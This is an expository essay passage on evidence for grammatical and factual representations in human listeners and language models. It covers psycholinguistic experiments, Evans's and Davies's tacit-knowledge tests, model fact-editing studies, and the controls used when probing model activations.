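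The experimenters recorded thirty sentences and made nine copies of each, with a click in a different place in each copy. Thirty-six people heard the sentence in one ear and the click in the other, then wrote the sentence down and marked where they had heard the click. They misplaced the click 80% of the time, and 66% of these errors were toward the main grammatical boundary. They were more accurate when the click was at that boundary.

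Speakers often pause or change pitch at a boundary, so listeners might have been responding to these cues. Garrett, Bever and Fodor dealt with this in 1966 by splicing a recording of "In order to catch his train George drove furiously to the station". They joined the part from "George" onwards to the words "The reporters assigned to". The main boundary fell before "George" in the first sentence and after it in the second, though the recording from "George" onwards was the same in both. In the train sentence, nine people placed the click at the boundary before "George" and none at the point after it. In the reporters sentence, one placed it before and eleven after. Results for five other pairs went in the same direction, though two weren't statistically significant.

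The splicing rules out a difference in the sound near the click, but people may still have guessed where the click was. They marked its position after the sentence had ended, and someone who couldn't remember it might choose a natural break. In 1973 Arthur Reber encouraged people to give an answer even when there had been no click, and they tended to place the imaginary clicks at grammatical boundaries. Psychologists severely criticised the method on such grounds and eventually abandoned it, according to *Click monitoring revisited* (Cohen and Mehler, 1996).

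Guessing probably doesn't fully explain why clause boundaries affect where people report hearing a click or tone. Bever, Hurtig and Handel (1975), in *Response Biases Do Not Account for the Effect of Clause Structure*, compared people's answers for sentences with and without a tone. The pattern of guesses could not explain how accurately people located tones between clauses, or how often they wrongly placed other tones there. Earlier, Holmes and Forster, in *Click location and syntactic structure*, had found that the extra accuracy at clause boundaries did not depend on the tendency to move clicks towards them. But Fukuda, in *Click Monitoring and the Perceptual Segmentation of Speech Sequences*, allowed for guessing and still found that people moved clicks towards boundaries marked only by sound, even in meaningless strings of letters, so grammar is not the only thing that can divide speech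 into chunks.

A later version of the task leaves less time for guessing. People press a key as soon as they hear the click, and a slow response suggests that the sentence is hard to process at that moment. Cohen and Mehler used pairs of French clauses that differ in one sound, such as "le savant qui connaît le docteur" (the scientist who knows the doctor) and "le savant que connaît le docteur" (the scientist whom the doctor knows). In two experiments, people responded 16 and 24 milliseconds more slowly to a click just after the second kind of clause than after the first. The second experiment found no such difference for a click before the end of the clause. These effects are small and were reliable across sentences only when Cohen and Mehler pooled the two experiments. In another experiment, people responded more slowly to sentences with reversible roles, but no more slowly to passives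 than to actives, whereas Slobin had found a delay for reversible passives.

In *Problems with click detection*, Cutler, Kearns and colleagues (1993) had tested English and French listeners on sentences in both languages. Both groups showed the same pattern of responses. The groups should have differed if understanding the sentence mattered, so Cutler and colleagues attributed the results mainly to how the sentences sounded. This explanation fits Cohen and Mehler's results less well, because their two kinds of clause sounded almost identical.

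At best, the click studies are evidence that people divide speech into fairly large units. Fodor and colleagues concluded in 1968 that people first divide speech into something like clauses, not into every phrase in a linguist's diagram. "Dogs chase cats" is a single clause, so this conclusion gives little reason to prefer "chase cats" to "dogs chase" as a unit.

### Structural priming

People tend to reuse sentence structures that they have just heard or spoken, an effect known as structural priming. Ungerer (2021), in *Using structural priming to test links*, credits Kathryn Bock with first demonstrating it in 1986. Bock's participants repeated a sentence aloud and then described an unrelated picture, believing that the experiment was about memory. After repeating a passive sentence, they were more likely to describe the picture with a passive, such as "The church is being struck by lightning".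 If one sentence makes another easier to produce, the two presumably share something in the speaker's mind.

Speakers who produce a passive after hearing one might be repeating the order of roles in its meaning and not its grammatical structure, since a passive usually mentions what is affected before what is responsible. In 1990 Bock and Helga Loebell tested this with sentences such as "The 747 was landing by the control tower", where "by" introduces a place and the aeroplane performs the action. A linguist's diagram of this sentence has the same shape as that of the passive "The 747 was alerted by the control tower". Sentences of the first kind led people to produce passives about as often as real passives did. Many psychologists took this as evidence that speakers have a representation of sentence structure that is independent of meaning.

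Holly Branigan and Martin Pickering argued in 2017 that priming was a better guide to such representations than the acceptability judgements linguists usually rely on. Priming has a clear advantage, since participants don't have to think about grammar. But several psychologists thought Branigan and Pickering were too confident. Meyer (2017), in *Structural priming is not a Royal Road to representations*, doubted that the method could give direct evidence about what speakers store. Martin, Huettig and Nieuwland (2017), in *Can structural priming answer the important questions about language?*, pointed out that priming draws on a kind of unconscious memory, which may differ from what people use to understand or produce a sentence.

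"The 747 was landing by the control tower" has the same shape as a passive, but it also shares the word "by". Ziegler, Bencini and colleagues (2019), in *How abstract is syntax?*, repeated the comparison and added sentences with other prepositions, such as "The 747 has landed near the airport control tower". Sentences with "by" again primed passives as strongly as passives did, but sentences with other prepositions did not prime them, so a shared shape was not enough to produce priming.

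Ziegler and colleagues then reviewed other evidence for abstract structure and argued that shared words, rhythm, the order of information, and whether the nouns refer to living things could account for much of it, and possibly all. Priming still involves more than repeating particular words. "The 747 was alerted by the control tower" and "The church is being struck by lightning" describe quite different events, so speakers must carry over something more general than either event. But Bock and Loebell's result no longer shows that speakers carry over structure without any content.

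### Brain rhythms

In 2016, Nai Ding and colleagues looked for signs of phrases in brain activity. They played Mandarin speakers a steady stream of four syllables per second while recording the magnetic fields their brains produced. Every four syllables made a sentence structured like "New plans gave hope", in which the first two syllables form a noun phrase and the last two a verb phrase. Phrases therefore came twice a second and sentences once. A computer voice produced each syllable separately, so nothing in the sound marked where a phrase or sentence ended.

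The recordings showed activity rising and falling four times a second, twice a second and once a second. English speakers who knew no Mandarin showed only the fastest rhythm, which matched the syllables, so the two slower rhythms depended on knowing the language. Ding and colleagues also reported that they could not attribute the slower rhythms to how predictable each word was.

Grammatical structure was still correlated with another cue, because sentences built to one pattern repeat the same kinds of word at fixed intervals. The third of every four words might be a verb, for instance. In 2018 Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang simulated a listener who recognises words but never combines them. They represented each word by a list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with in large collections of text, and analysed the resulting stream as Ding's group had analysed the brain recordings.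 The simulation produced the same slow rhythms as the recordings. Similar words, and therefore similar numbers, recurred once a second, and a pattern that repeats once a second can also contain a rhythm of two per second.

Frank and Yang had shown that information about single words could produce the rhythm, but not that it does so in the brain. In 2020, Jin, Lu and Ding tried to separate the explanations by asking people to group words in a sequence, putting similar words together in one task and dissimilar words together in another. Brain activity followed the groups people had to form, not the similarity of the words. This favours grouping as the source of the rhythm. It also means the rhythm isn't specific to grammar, because listeners can produce it with a rule they learned for the experiment.

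### What a convincing test requires

Someone who wants to know whether "chase cats" is a unit for listeners should state a linking hypothesis before collecting data. The hypothesis might be that listeners locate a click more accurately just before "chase" than just after it. It also needs support from undisputed cases. If clicks don't move to the edges of ordinary clauses, for example, we can't learn anything about "chase cats" from the fact that they don't move to its edge either. Slevc and Ivanova (2017) similarly argue in *The relationship between priming and linguistic representations is mediated by processing constraints* that researchers need to understand how people process a sentence before they can infer from priming what people store.

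Correlated cues are harder to deal with, because experimenters can only control for the ones they think of. Bock and Loebell, for example, removed the similarity in meaning but left the word "by" in place. Frank and Yang's approach helps because it tests how much of the result a rival explanation can produce. They built a model of the rival explanation and ran it on the original materials. Researchers who train probes on language models use control tasks in a similar way.

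Several kinds of evidence together can be more convincing than one if they don't share a weakness. *Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, an essay on a philosophy blog, uses several kinds to argue that people build representations of phrases as they listen. Two of these, priming and Ding's brain rhythms, are open to explanations in terms of words. But the essay also cites an early electrical response in the brain to ungrammatical phrases, which differs from the response to odd meanings, and readers' difficulty with sentences that they have begun to parse wrongly. For example, "Have the sick soldiers" could begin a question or an order, so a reader who expects a question has to start again on reaching "sent home". Some psychologists explain such errors by how often people have met each construction. The essay argues that these are frequencies of phrase structures,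 so the reader must still represent the phrases.

This is a good argument that people group words as they listen, but it doesn't decide between two grammars that group them differently, which was Quine's objection. The evidence about rules is much weaker. The essay finds no decisive reason to think people store a grammar's rules as a kind of list to consult, and suggests the rules may instead be built into the mechanism that assembles the phrases.

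## Tacit knowledge and the test of a common cause

A mechanism can work by a rule without containing any statement of the rule. But many rules fit the same behaviour, as Quine objected, so linguists need a way to find out which one the mechanism works by. In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test based on how people learn and lose a language. Two theories can give the same results for every sentence but different causes of speakers' understanding, and those causes affect both learning and loss.

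### A language of a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Every sentence is a predicate followed by a name, which gives a hundred sentences. Suppose *a* refers to John, *b* refers to Harry, *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". Then *Fa* means that John is bald, and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

Here are two theories of what the sentences mean:

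- List theory: a hundred axioms (basic statements), one for each sentence. One axiom states that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. Another states that *Ga* is true if and only if John is happy, and nothing connects the two.
- Word theory: twenty-one axioms. Ten state what the names refer to, and ten state what the predicates are true of. The last states that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to.

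The word theory gives the meaning of *Fa* by combining the axioms for *a* (John) and *F* (true of bald things) using the last axiom. This makes *Fa* true if and only if John is bald, as in the list theory. The two theories also give the same meanings for the other ninety-nine sentences, so a linguist can't choose between them by asking speakers what the sentences mean.

Evans treated each theory as a claim about causes. According to the list theory, a speaker has a hundred separate internal states, and each explains how the speaker understands one sentence. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, quotes Evans as requiring the speaker to have twenty states for the word theory, one for each word. Two of these states explain the speaker's reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps to explain the reactions to ten sentences.

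The two theories lead to different predictions about learning. Suppose a teacher explains ten sentences that have no words in common: *Fa*, *Gb*, *Hc* and so on up to *Oj*. If the word theory is right, a learner who can tell names from predicates may then understand the other ninety sentences without help, whereas if the list theory is right, the learner understands only the ten that the teacher explained.

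The predictions about forgetting differ as well:

| What the speaker loses | List theory | Word theory |
|---|---|---|
| One state | One sentence, such as *Fa* | Ten sentences: if the state is the one for *a*, then *Fa*, *Ga*, *Ha* and so on up to *Oa* |
| Two states | Two sentences | Nineteen sentences for a name and a predicate, which share one sentence; twenty for two names or two predicates |

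A speaker with a hundred independent states could lose every sentence containing *a* by chance. But if ten of the states failed at random, the probability that the ten lost sentences all shared a word would be about one in 870 billion.

This calculation relies on the linking hypothesis that the states fail independently. If the brain stored all the sentences containing *a* next to one another, one small injury could destroy ten states at once. Evans thought a satisfactory account of the nervous system would settle such doubts. Wright thought Evans had this backwards, because scientists would use the evidence about learning and loss to decide which account of the nervous system to accept.

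### Less than belief

Evans did not think that speakers believe the axioms. A belief can serve many purposes, depending on what else a person believes and wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She might refuse to eat it, keep her friends away from it, serve it to her enemies, or take a spoonful every day to try to become immune. A rat that has been sick after eating the soup only avoids it, so there is no reason to credit the rat with a belief about poison.

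Speakers' grasp of an axiom is more like the rat's avoidance, because they use it only to understand sentences. Evans therefore defined tacit knowledge as a disposition. Speakers tacitly know that *a* refers to John if, on hearing a sentence that combines *a* with any predicate they tacitly know, they are disposed to judge that the sentence is true if and only if that predicate is true of John. He meant an actual state that produces these judgements, not just the pattern they follow. The definition also avoids Stich's complaint about the word "knowledge", since Evans's claim would be the same if he had used another word.

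The definition is circular because it explains tacit knowledge of names in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright granted that ordinary ideas about understanding a word are circular in the same way. But he thought a good description of a disposition should specify its causes and effects without mentioning a second disposition that can only be explained in terms of the first.

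### The twenty-first axiom

The word theory has twenty-one axioms, but Evans mentioned only twenty states. As Wright pointed out, this is because someone with Evans's twenty dispositions already responds correctly to every combination of a predicate and a name, so the axiom about combining them has nothing left to describe. Yet without that axiom, nobody could derive the meaning of any sentence from the theory.

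In 1987 the philosopher Martin Davies refined Evans's proposal by requiring the causal structure in the speaker to mirror the structure of the theory's derivations. If several derivations use the same axiom, one state must help cause the speaker's understanding of all the corresponding sentences. All hundred derivations in the word theory use the axiom for combination, so a speaker who tacitly knows this theory must have a single state that helps cause their understanding of all hundred sentences.

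This requirement can separate theories that differ by a single axiom. For example, one could drop the axiom for combination and build its content into the axioms for the predicates. The axiom for *F* would then be that *F* followed by any name is true if and only if whatever the name refers to is bald. This theory has twenty axioms and gives the same meanings, but no axiom is used in all hundred derivations. If a single fault left a speaker unable to understand any of the sentences, and a single repair restored understanding of all hundred, that would favour the theory with twenty-one axioms.

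### Level 1.5

Wright's more serious objection was that a linguist could keep the list theory and add a hypothesis about causes, for instance that a single state of the nervous system is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. The expanded theory would predict the same patterns of learning and loss as the word theory without any claim about what *a* refers to, so the evidence gives no reason to prefer a theory that includes one.

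Wright suggested starting from a different problem, how a homing pigeon finds its way from an unfamiliar place. A theorist could write a program that uses what the pigeon can sense to work out which way it should fly. Biologists would then investigate whether pigeons embody the program, without having to suppose that pigeons believe any of it. A theory of meaning could be a program of this kind for sentences, and its axioms would not have to match states of the brain one for one. Wright admitted that the proposal depends on an account of what it is for a system to embody information, and that he did not have one.

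Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, offered something close to such an account. He started from the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for explaining a system that processes information. Level 1 specifies what the system computes and why, level 2 specifies the steps by which it does so, and level 3 specifies the hardware. Peacocke added a "level 1.5", which specifies the information that the steps draw on.

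In Evans's language, one speaker might look up the name first and another the predicate. They follow different steps, but both draw on the information that *a* refers to John and that *F* is true of bald things. A speaker who has memorised the hundred sentences reaches the same results from different information. Level 1.5 likewise distinguishes a brain that calculates distances from one that looks them up in a table.

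In a 1989 paper on when a grammar is psychologically real, Peacocke applied the idea to rules. A rule is real for a speaker if the mechanism behind the speaker's understanding draws on the information that the rule states. This requires more than a common cause, and it gives a reply to Wright. It is not enough for a state to be involved in understanding every sentence with *a*. The state must also carry the information that *a* refers to John. The reply still needs an account of how to tell what information a state carries. In *Psychosyntax* (2017), Pereplyotchik reported that cognitive scientists had reached no consensus about the defences of tacit knowledge by Davies, Peacocke and others.

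### Davies's conditions for neural networks

In 1990 Davies asked whether a neural network could have tacit knowledge of a rule. He was looking for something between a rule written in a program's code and a rule that merely fits a system's behaviour.

Davies set three conditions, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains using a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

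- Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs must represent something. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "Paris" clearly do.
- Causal systematicity: where several pairs of input and output follow one pattern, a single component must help to produce all of them. Every question about where the Eiffel Tower is should pass through one component, and every question about where the Brandenburg Gate is should pass through another.
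- Syntactic structure: inputs that belong to one pattern must share a physical property that sends them to the right component. "Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.

Davies called the shared component a causal common factor. A network that has memorised each answer separately has none, even if it never makes a mistake. Researchers could in principle tell the two networks apart by changing a component. In the network with a common factor, changing that factor would alter the answers to all the questions about the Eiffel Tower, while in the memorising network a change would alter only one answer.

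He thought that networks with distributed representations, which spread each item over many units, would fail the condition of syntactic structure. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had argued that such a network's pattern of activity for "coffee" varies with context, so it differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the patterns share no exact property, nothing guarantees that they engage the same component. Many supporters of neural networks would have accepted this conclusion. According to *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the standard view among them was that a linguist's theory describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, and that tacit knowledge of the theory does not explain that behaviour.

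However, the condition doesn't distinguish a distributed network that handles new sentences correctly from a table of memorised answers that can't handle any new sentence. Both fail it, although Evans's tests of learning would separate them.

### Budding's weaker condition

Budding accepts the conditions of semantic description and causal systematicity but weakens the condition of syntactic structure. The weaker version requires only that inputs with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, rather than share an identical property. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings, and Budding argues that this closeness leads the model to process them similarly.

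Closeness probably can't serve this purpose. "Paris" and "Berlin" occur in similar contexts, as do "key" and "keys", but a model has to treat the words in each pair differently. Closeness is also a matter of degree, so it doesn't determine which inputs belong together. For single words, language models may not need the weaker condition. Apart from any marking of its position, a token usually enters the model as the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, so sentences containing "Eiffel Tower" usually share the same initial numbers for that name. Smolensky's problem arises in later layers, where context has altered the activations, and with descriptions such as "the iron tower beside the Seine", which share few words with the name.

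Budding's case therefore depends mostly on evidence for a common factor, which comes from a 2022 study of fact editing by Kevin Meng and colleagues. Working with early GPT models, they first tried to find where a model stores a fact. They corrupted the activations for a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" until the model no longer answered correctly, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Neurons in the middle layers were especially important. Meng's group proposed that these neurons work like an index, responding to the pattern for a subject by adding facts about it to the activation.

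They then changed the weights of one middle layer so that the pattern at the last token of the subject, "Tower", would retrieve "Rome". This changes the model permanently, unlike an intervention on activations. The edited model gave the new location for the original prompt and usually for paraphrases of it, while most answers about other subjects stayed the same. After a similar edit that placed the tower in Berlin, a model wrote that people walking to the Eiffel Tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

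Budding argues that this is the pattern we would expect from a causal common factor, and takes it as compelling but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge. Budding also uses it to support the weaker condition, reasoning that the model must be processing paraphrases in similar ways. The evidence for the two conditions therefore comes largely from the same result.

### What an edit can show

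An edit that carries over to paraphrases rules out the possibility that the model memorised a separate answer for each wording and the edit replaced only one of them. But the paraphrases usually contain the words "Eiffel Tower", and the edit acts at the end of those words, so it could affect all those paraphrases even if the unedited model looked up the location somewhere else. The plural-verb latent in Pythia-70m is a reason for caution, because the unaltered model didn't use it for agreement with the subject.

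Removing information would be a more direct test than editing it. If one component supplies the tower's location however the question is worded, disabling that component should remove the answer to every such question and leave other answers unchanged. This is Evans's test of forgetting, whereas an edit is closer to teaching the model something new. Meng's group did corrupt and restore activations, which provided evidence about the unedited model, but a later study questioned how this evidence relates to the edits.

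Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that edits at other locations worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. Budding accepts that tracing may therefore not reliably find common factors. Models may store a fact redundantly over several layers, or a strong enough change almost anywhere along the route may override the model's original answer. In either case, a successful edit in a particular layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

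Budding also notes that edits sometimes fail to carry over, or alter unrelated answers, perhaps because the same neurons take part in several processes. In 2023 Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a GPT model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre in a prompt then made the model more likely to answer "Rome" to an unrelated question about Barack Obama. This suggests that the edit had partly linked the words "Louvre" and "Rome", rather than simply replacing one location with another.

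Edits can also have too little effect. In 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested edited models on questions that require reasoning from the edited fact. For example, an edit that changes who the British prime minister is should also change the answer to who is married to the British prime minister. The models usually gave the edited fact correctly but did very badly on its consequences. There could still be a common factor, since a component could supply the answer to every direct question without affecting anything else. But by Evans's standard, such a component would resemble the rat's avoidance of the soup more than Susie's belief about it. The walk past the Brandenburg Gate is an encouraging exception, although it might only reflect how often "Berlin" and "Brandenburg Gate" occur together.

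Meng's results make it likely that the model uses some of the same processing for different wordings of a question. They are much weaker evidence that this happens at the edited layer, or that the layer carries the fact that the tower is in Paris.

### How finely the test separates theories

A shared component isn't enough to show a common factor, because every answer depends on the whole model. Evans's state for *a* must also play no part in the other ninety sentences. Real networks meet this requirement only to some degree, and Davies's conditions don't set a threshold.

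A network may also have a common factor that covers a different class of cases from the linguist's rule. The agreement circuit in pythia-1b fails on adverbs, so it is a common factor for only part of what grammarians call agreement. BERT encodes what grammarians treat as one property separately for nouns and verbs.

Applied to the loss of whole sentences, the test can't separate the two grammars for "dogs chase cats" that Quine's objection concerns. They differ over whether "chase" joins "cats" or "dogs" first. Each needs the same four words and two rules of combination, and all eight sentences use both rules. If speakers forget "chase", both grammars predict that they lose four sentences. If they forget "dogs", both predict that they lose six, leaving only "cats chase cats" and "cats fear cats". If they lose either rule, both predict that they lose all eight.

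To tell them apart, researchers would have to look at intermediate steps. Someone who had lost only the rule for joining a subject to a verb phrase might still be able to assemble "chase cats" but not "dogs chase". In a language model, researchers could look for a component that combines "chase" with "cats" before "dogs" affects the result. But a linguist could still reply, following Chomsky, that a grammar is not a claim about processing.

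Some rivals may also be impossible to separate with any such evidence. Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, considers the view that tacitly knowing a grammar consists in having a computational state with the right causes and effects. He argues that anyone who meets these conditions for one grammar also meets them for many others, which assign different sounds, structures and meanings to expressions. If so, either tacit knowledge of a grammar doesn't settle what a speaker's words mean, or it is something other than such a state. He prefers the first conclusion but does not claim to have established it.

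If Balcarras is right, the common cause test rules out some theories but leaves more than one. The test is still useful, because the difference between a list and a system of words affects what a speaker or a model will do with a new sentence.

### Whether the common factor must carry the content

Budding, following Davies, does not require the common factor itself to represent anything. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, and the factor must connect them in the right pattern. This is a practical choice, because researchers often can't say what a component of a network represents, but it leaves Wright's objection unanswered.

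Suppose a speaker of Evans's language has memorised all hundred sentences, and the ten containing *a* can be reached only through a single gate. When the gate fails, the speaker loses exactly those ten, as the word theory predicts. The gate is a causal common factor, but it only opens and closes, and no state in the speaker carries the information that *a* refers to John. A similar component in a language model might be necessary for every deceptive answer without representing deception.

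Evidence about learning would reveal the gate, since the speaker would have had to learn the ten sentences one at a time. Trying to change what *a* refers to would also reveal it. If a speaker fits the word theory, changing one state would make all ten sentences about somebody else, whereas the speaker with the gate would need ten changes. Edits and interchange interventions can therefore reveal more than removal does, because they test whether the output varies with a state's content, not only whether it depends on the state's presence.

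Even then, the content may differ from what the researcher supposes. If researchers replace a model's activation for "Eiffel Tower" with its activation for "Brandenburg Gate", and the model then says the tower is in Berlin, the activation may carry the city, or only the identity of the monument, which later layers use to look up the city. Asking how tall the monument is would help to tell which, because an activation that carried only the city should leave that answer unchanged.

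## What a probe shows

Before researchers can test what information an activation carries, they need a candidate layer, token and direction that seem to correlate with a property. They usually find these by training a linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

To make a probe for grammatical number, researchers record the activations of a few thousand nouns at one layer, label them 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and keep some of them for testing. For each activation, the probe calculates a score and turns it into a probability that the noun is plural:

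score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The activation consists of the numbers h₁ to hₙ, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. For example, if the activation has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1.2, 0.4, −1) and the constant is −0.5, then the score is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The probe switches from "singular" to "plural" at a score of 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to make the probabilities of the correct labels as high as possible. Most researchers also penalise large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

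The probe's score rises fastest along the direction of its weights, but the model may not store grammatical number in that direction. Suppose the first entry in each activation is a measure of the sentence's length, plus 1 if the noun is plural, and the second entry is the length alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so it gives a large negative weight to an entry that carries no information about plurals.

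Another common way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation for singular nouns from the average for plural nouns. In this example, the second number would get a weight of zero, as long as both kinds of noun occur in sentences of similar length. The two methods find different directions from the same labels. This may be one reason the truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues analysed gave most weight to components that mattered little to the model's answer.

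A probe's accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly, and it means little without a comparison. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT for several properties. Their probe for names, such as those of people and places, was right 93.5% of the time, but always giving the most common label would have scored 86.1%. Their probe for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, was right only 76.0% of the time, compared with 11.4% for always giving the most common label.

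### What the analyst chooses

The analyst supplies the labels, and with them a theory of which categories matter. Elazar and colleagues used two sets of part-of-speech tags, one with 45 tags and one with 12. The larger set separates singular nouns from plural ones, for example. Probes predicted the 45 tags from BERT's activations with 89.5% accuracy and the 12 tags with 92.3%. These probes can't settle which set suits English better, because they could recover both.

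The way researchers record activations also affects what they find. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or how pleasant people find them. They gave the models each word alone, in a question about its meaning, and in 50 ordinary sentences, averaging the activations across the sentences. All 58 properties were easier to read from the activations when the word had a context, and the layers where they seemed strongest also changed. These differences were about as large as the differences between models. If a probe finds emotional tone in a model's middle layers, that result therefore depends partly on how researchers recorded the activations.

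The choice of classifier can matter even more. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain its final answer to a multiple-choice question while it is still reasoning. A linear probe predicted the answer correctly 32% of the time, while an attention probe, which learns which tokens to draw on, did so 88% of the time. Researchers who had tried only the linear probe would have concluded that the activations contained little information about the answer.

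A more powerful classifier isn't always better, because with enough examples it could learn to identify a sentence's grammar from a list of its words alone. Its success would then be no evidence that the model had computed the grammar. Researchers have developed several controls for this problem.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a 2018 language model. They built a control task by giving every word a random tag, so "keys" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

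| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the large network are equally accurate on real tags, but the network can learn almost any list of tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity. Its higher accuracy may be only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

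Critics objected that the two tasks aren't comparable. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the model as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe, but a difference in selectivity of a few points between two probes is hard to interpret.

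### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagined that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch uncompressed, at about 5.5 bits per label, because each label is one of 45 possible tags. Both train the same probe on this batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label takes one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.015 bits if the probe gave it 0.99. Alice and Bob then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the activations encode the tags in a simple way, the probe predicts well early and the whole message is short.

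On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The gap was much larger in the length of the message needed to send the tags, which was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still needed a shorter message, 173 kilobits against 302.

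Both methods remain in use. Barez and colleagues recommend selectivity as a check on probe accuracy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how to measure description length. Many researchers now simply shuffle the labels. Tikhomirova and Wulff did so, and in *Reasoning Theater* an attention probe with random labels scored 28%, about chance. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a more direct check in one of its tests of moral content. The probe must score at least ten percentage points higher than a classifier whose only input is which words occur.

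Engineers who only want a working classifier don't need to know whether the probe's direction is a feature of the model, provided the classifier keeps working on new data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, compares linear probes with more elaborate ones and with language models that do the same job.

### Removing what the probe found

A property can pass all these checks even if the model doesn't use it. Elazar and colleagues tested for use by removing properties from BERT's activations and measuring whether the model still predicted words correctly, a method they called amnesic probing. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to detect it, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

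In one study of BERT, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Removing this information from the last layer slightly increased BERT's accuracy at predicting words, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT's accuracy fell when the property was removed.

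BERT may make a little use of phrases, despite the earlier result. In that test, unlike in its training, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases begin lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions.

The method could also remove too much. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions from activations of only 768 numbers. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting random directions instead still reduced it to 12.3%. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of them. They then tried two newer methods that delete only one direction per category,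 which meant 41 for grammatical relations. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with one method and 86.8% with the other, while deleting 41 random directions left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use information associated with grammatical relations, but its accuracy depends on that information far less than the original figures suggested.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews.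 A simple probe could still tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

With so few sentences, the probe may have fitted accidental patterns. But it could also have found a real pattern, since even random weights give different words different numbers. A probe can learn that the numbers for "awful" go with bad reviews, although the network has not learned what "awful" means.

The paper proposes a random-network baseline. Researchers run the same analysis on the real model and on a number of copies with random weights, and then calculate a p-value:

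p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (number of random copies + 1)

If two of 100 random copies match the real model, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. With only 20 copies, p can still be below the usual threshold of 0.05.

With 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. In a third experiment, the researchers looked for the latitude and longitude of places in the activations of pythia-160m, another model in the Pythia family. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell gradually to 38% through the random layers but stayed higher through the trained ones, with a clear difference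 by the end. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

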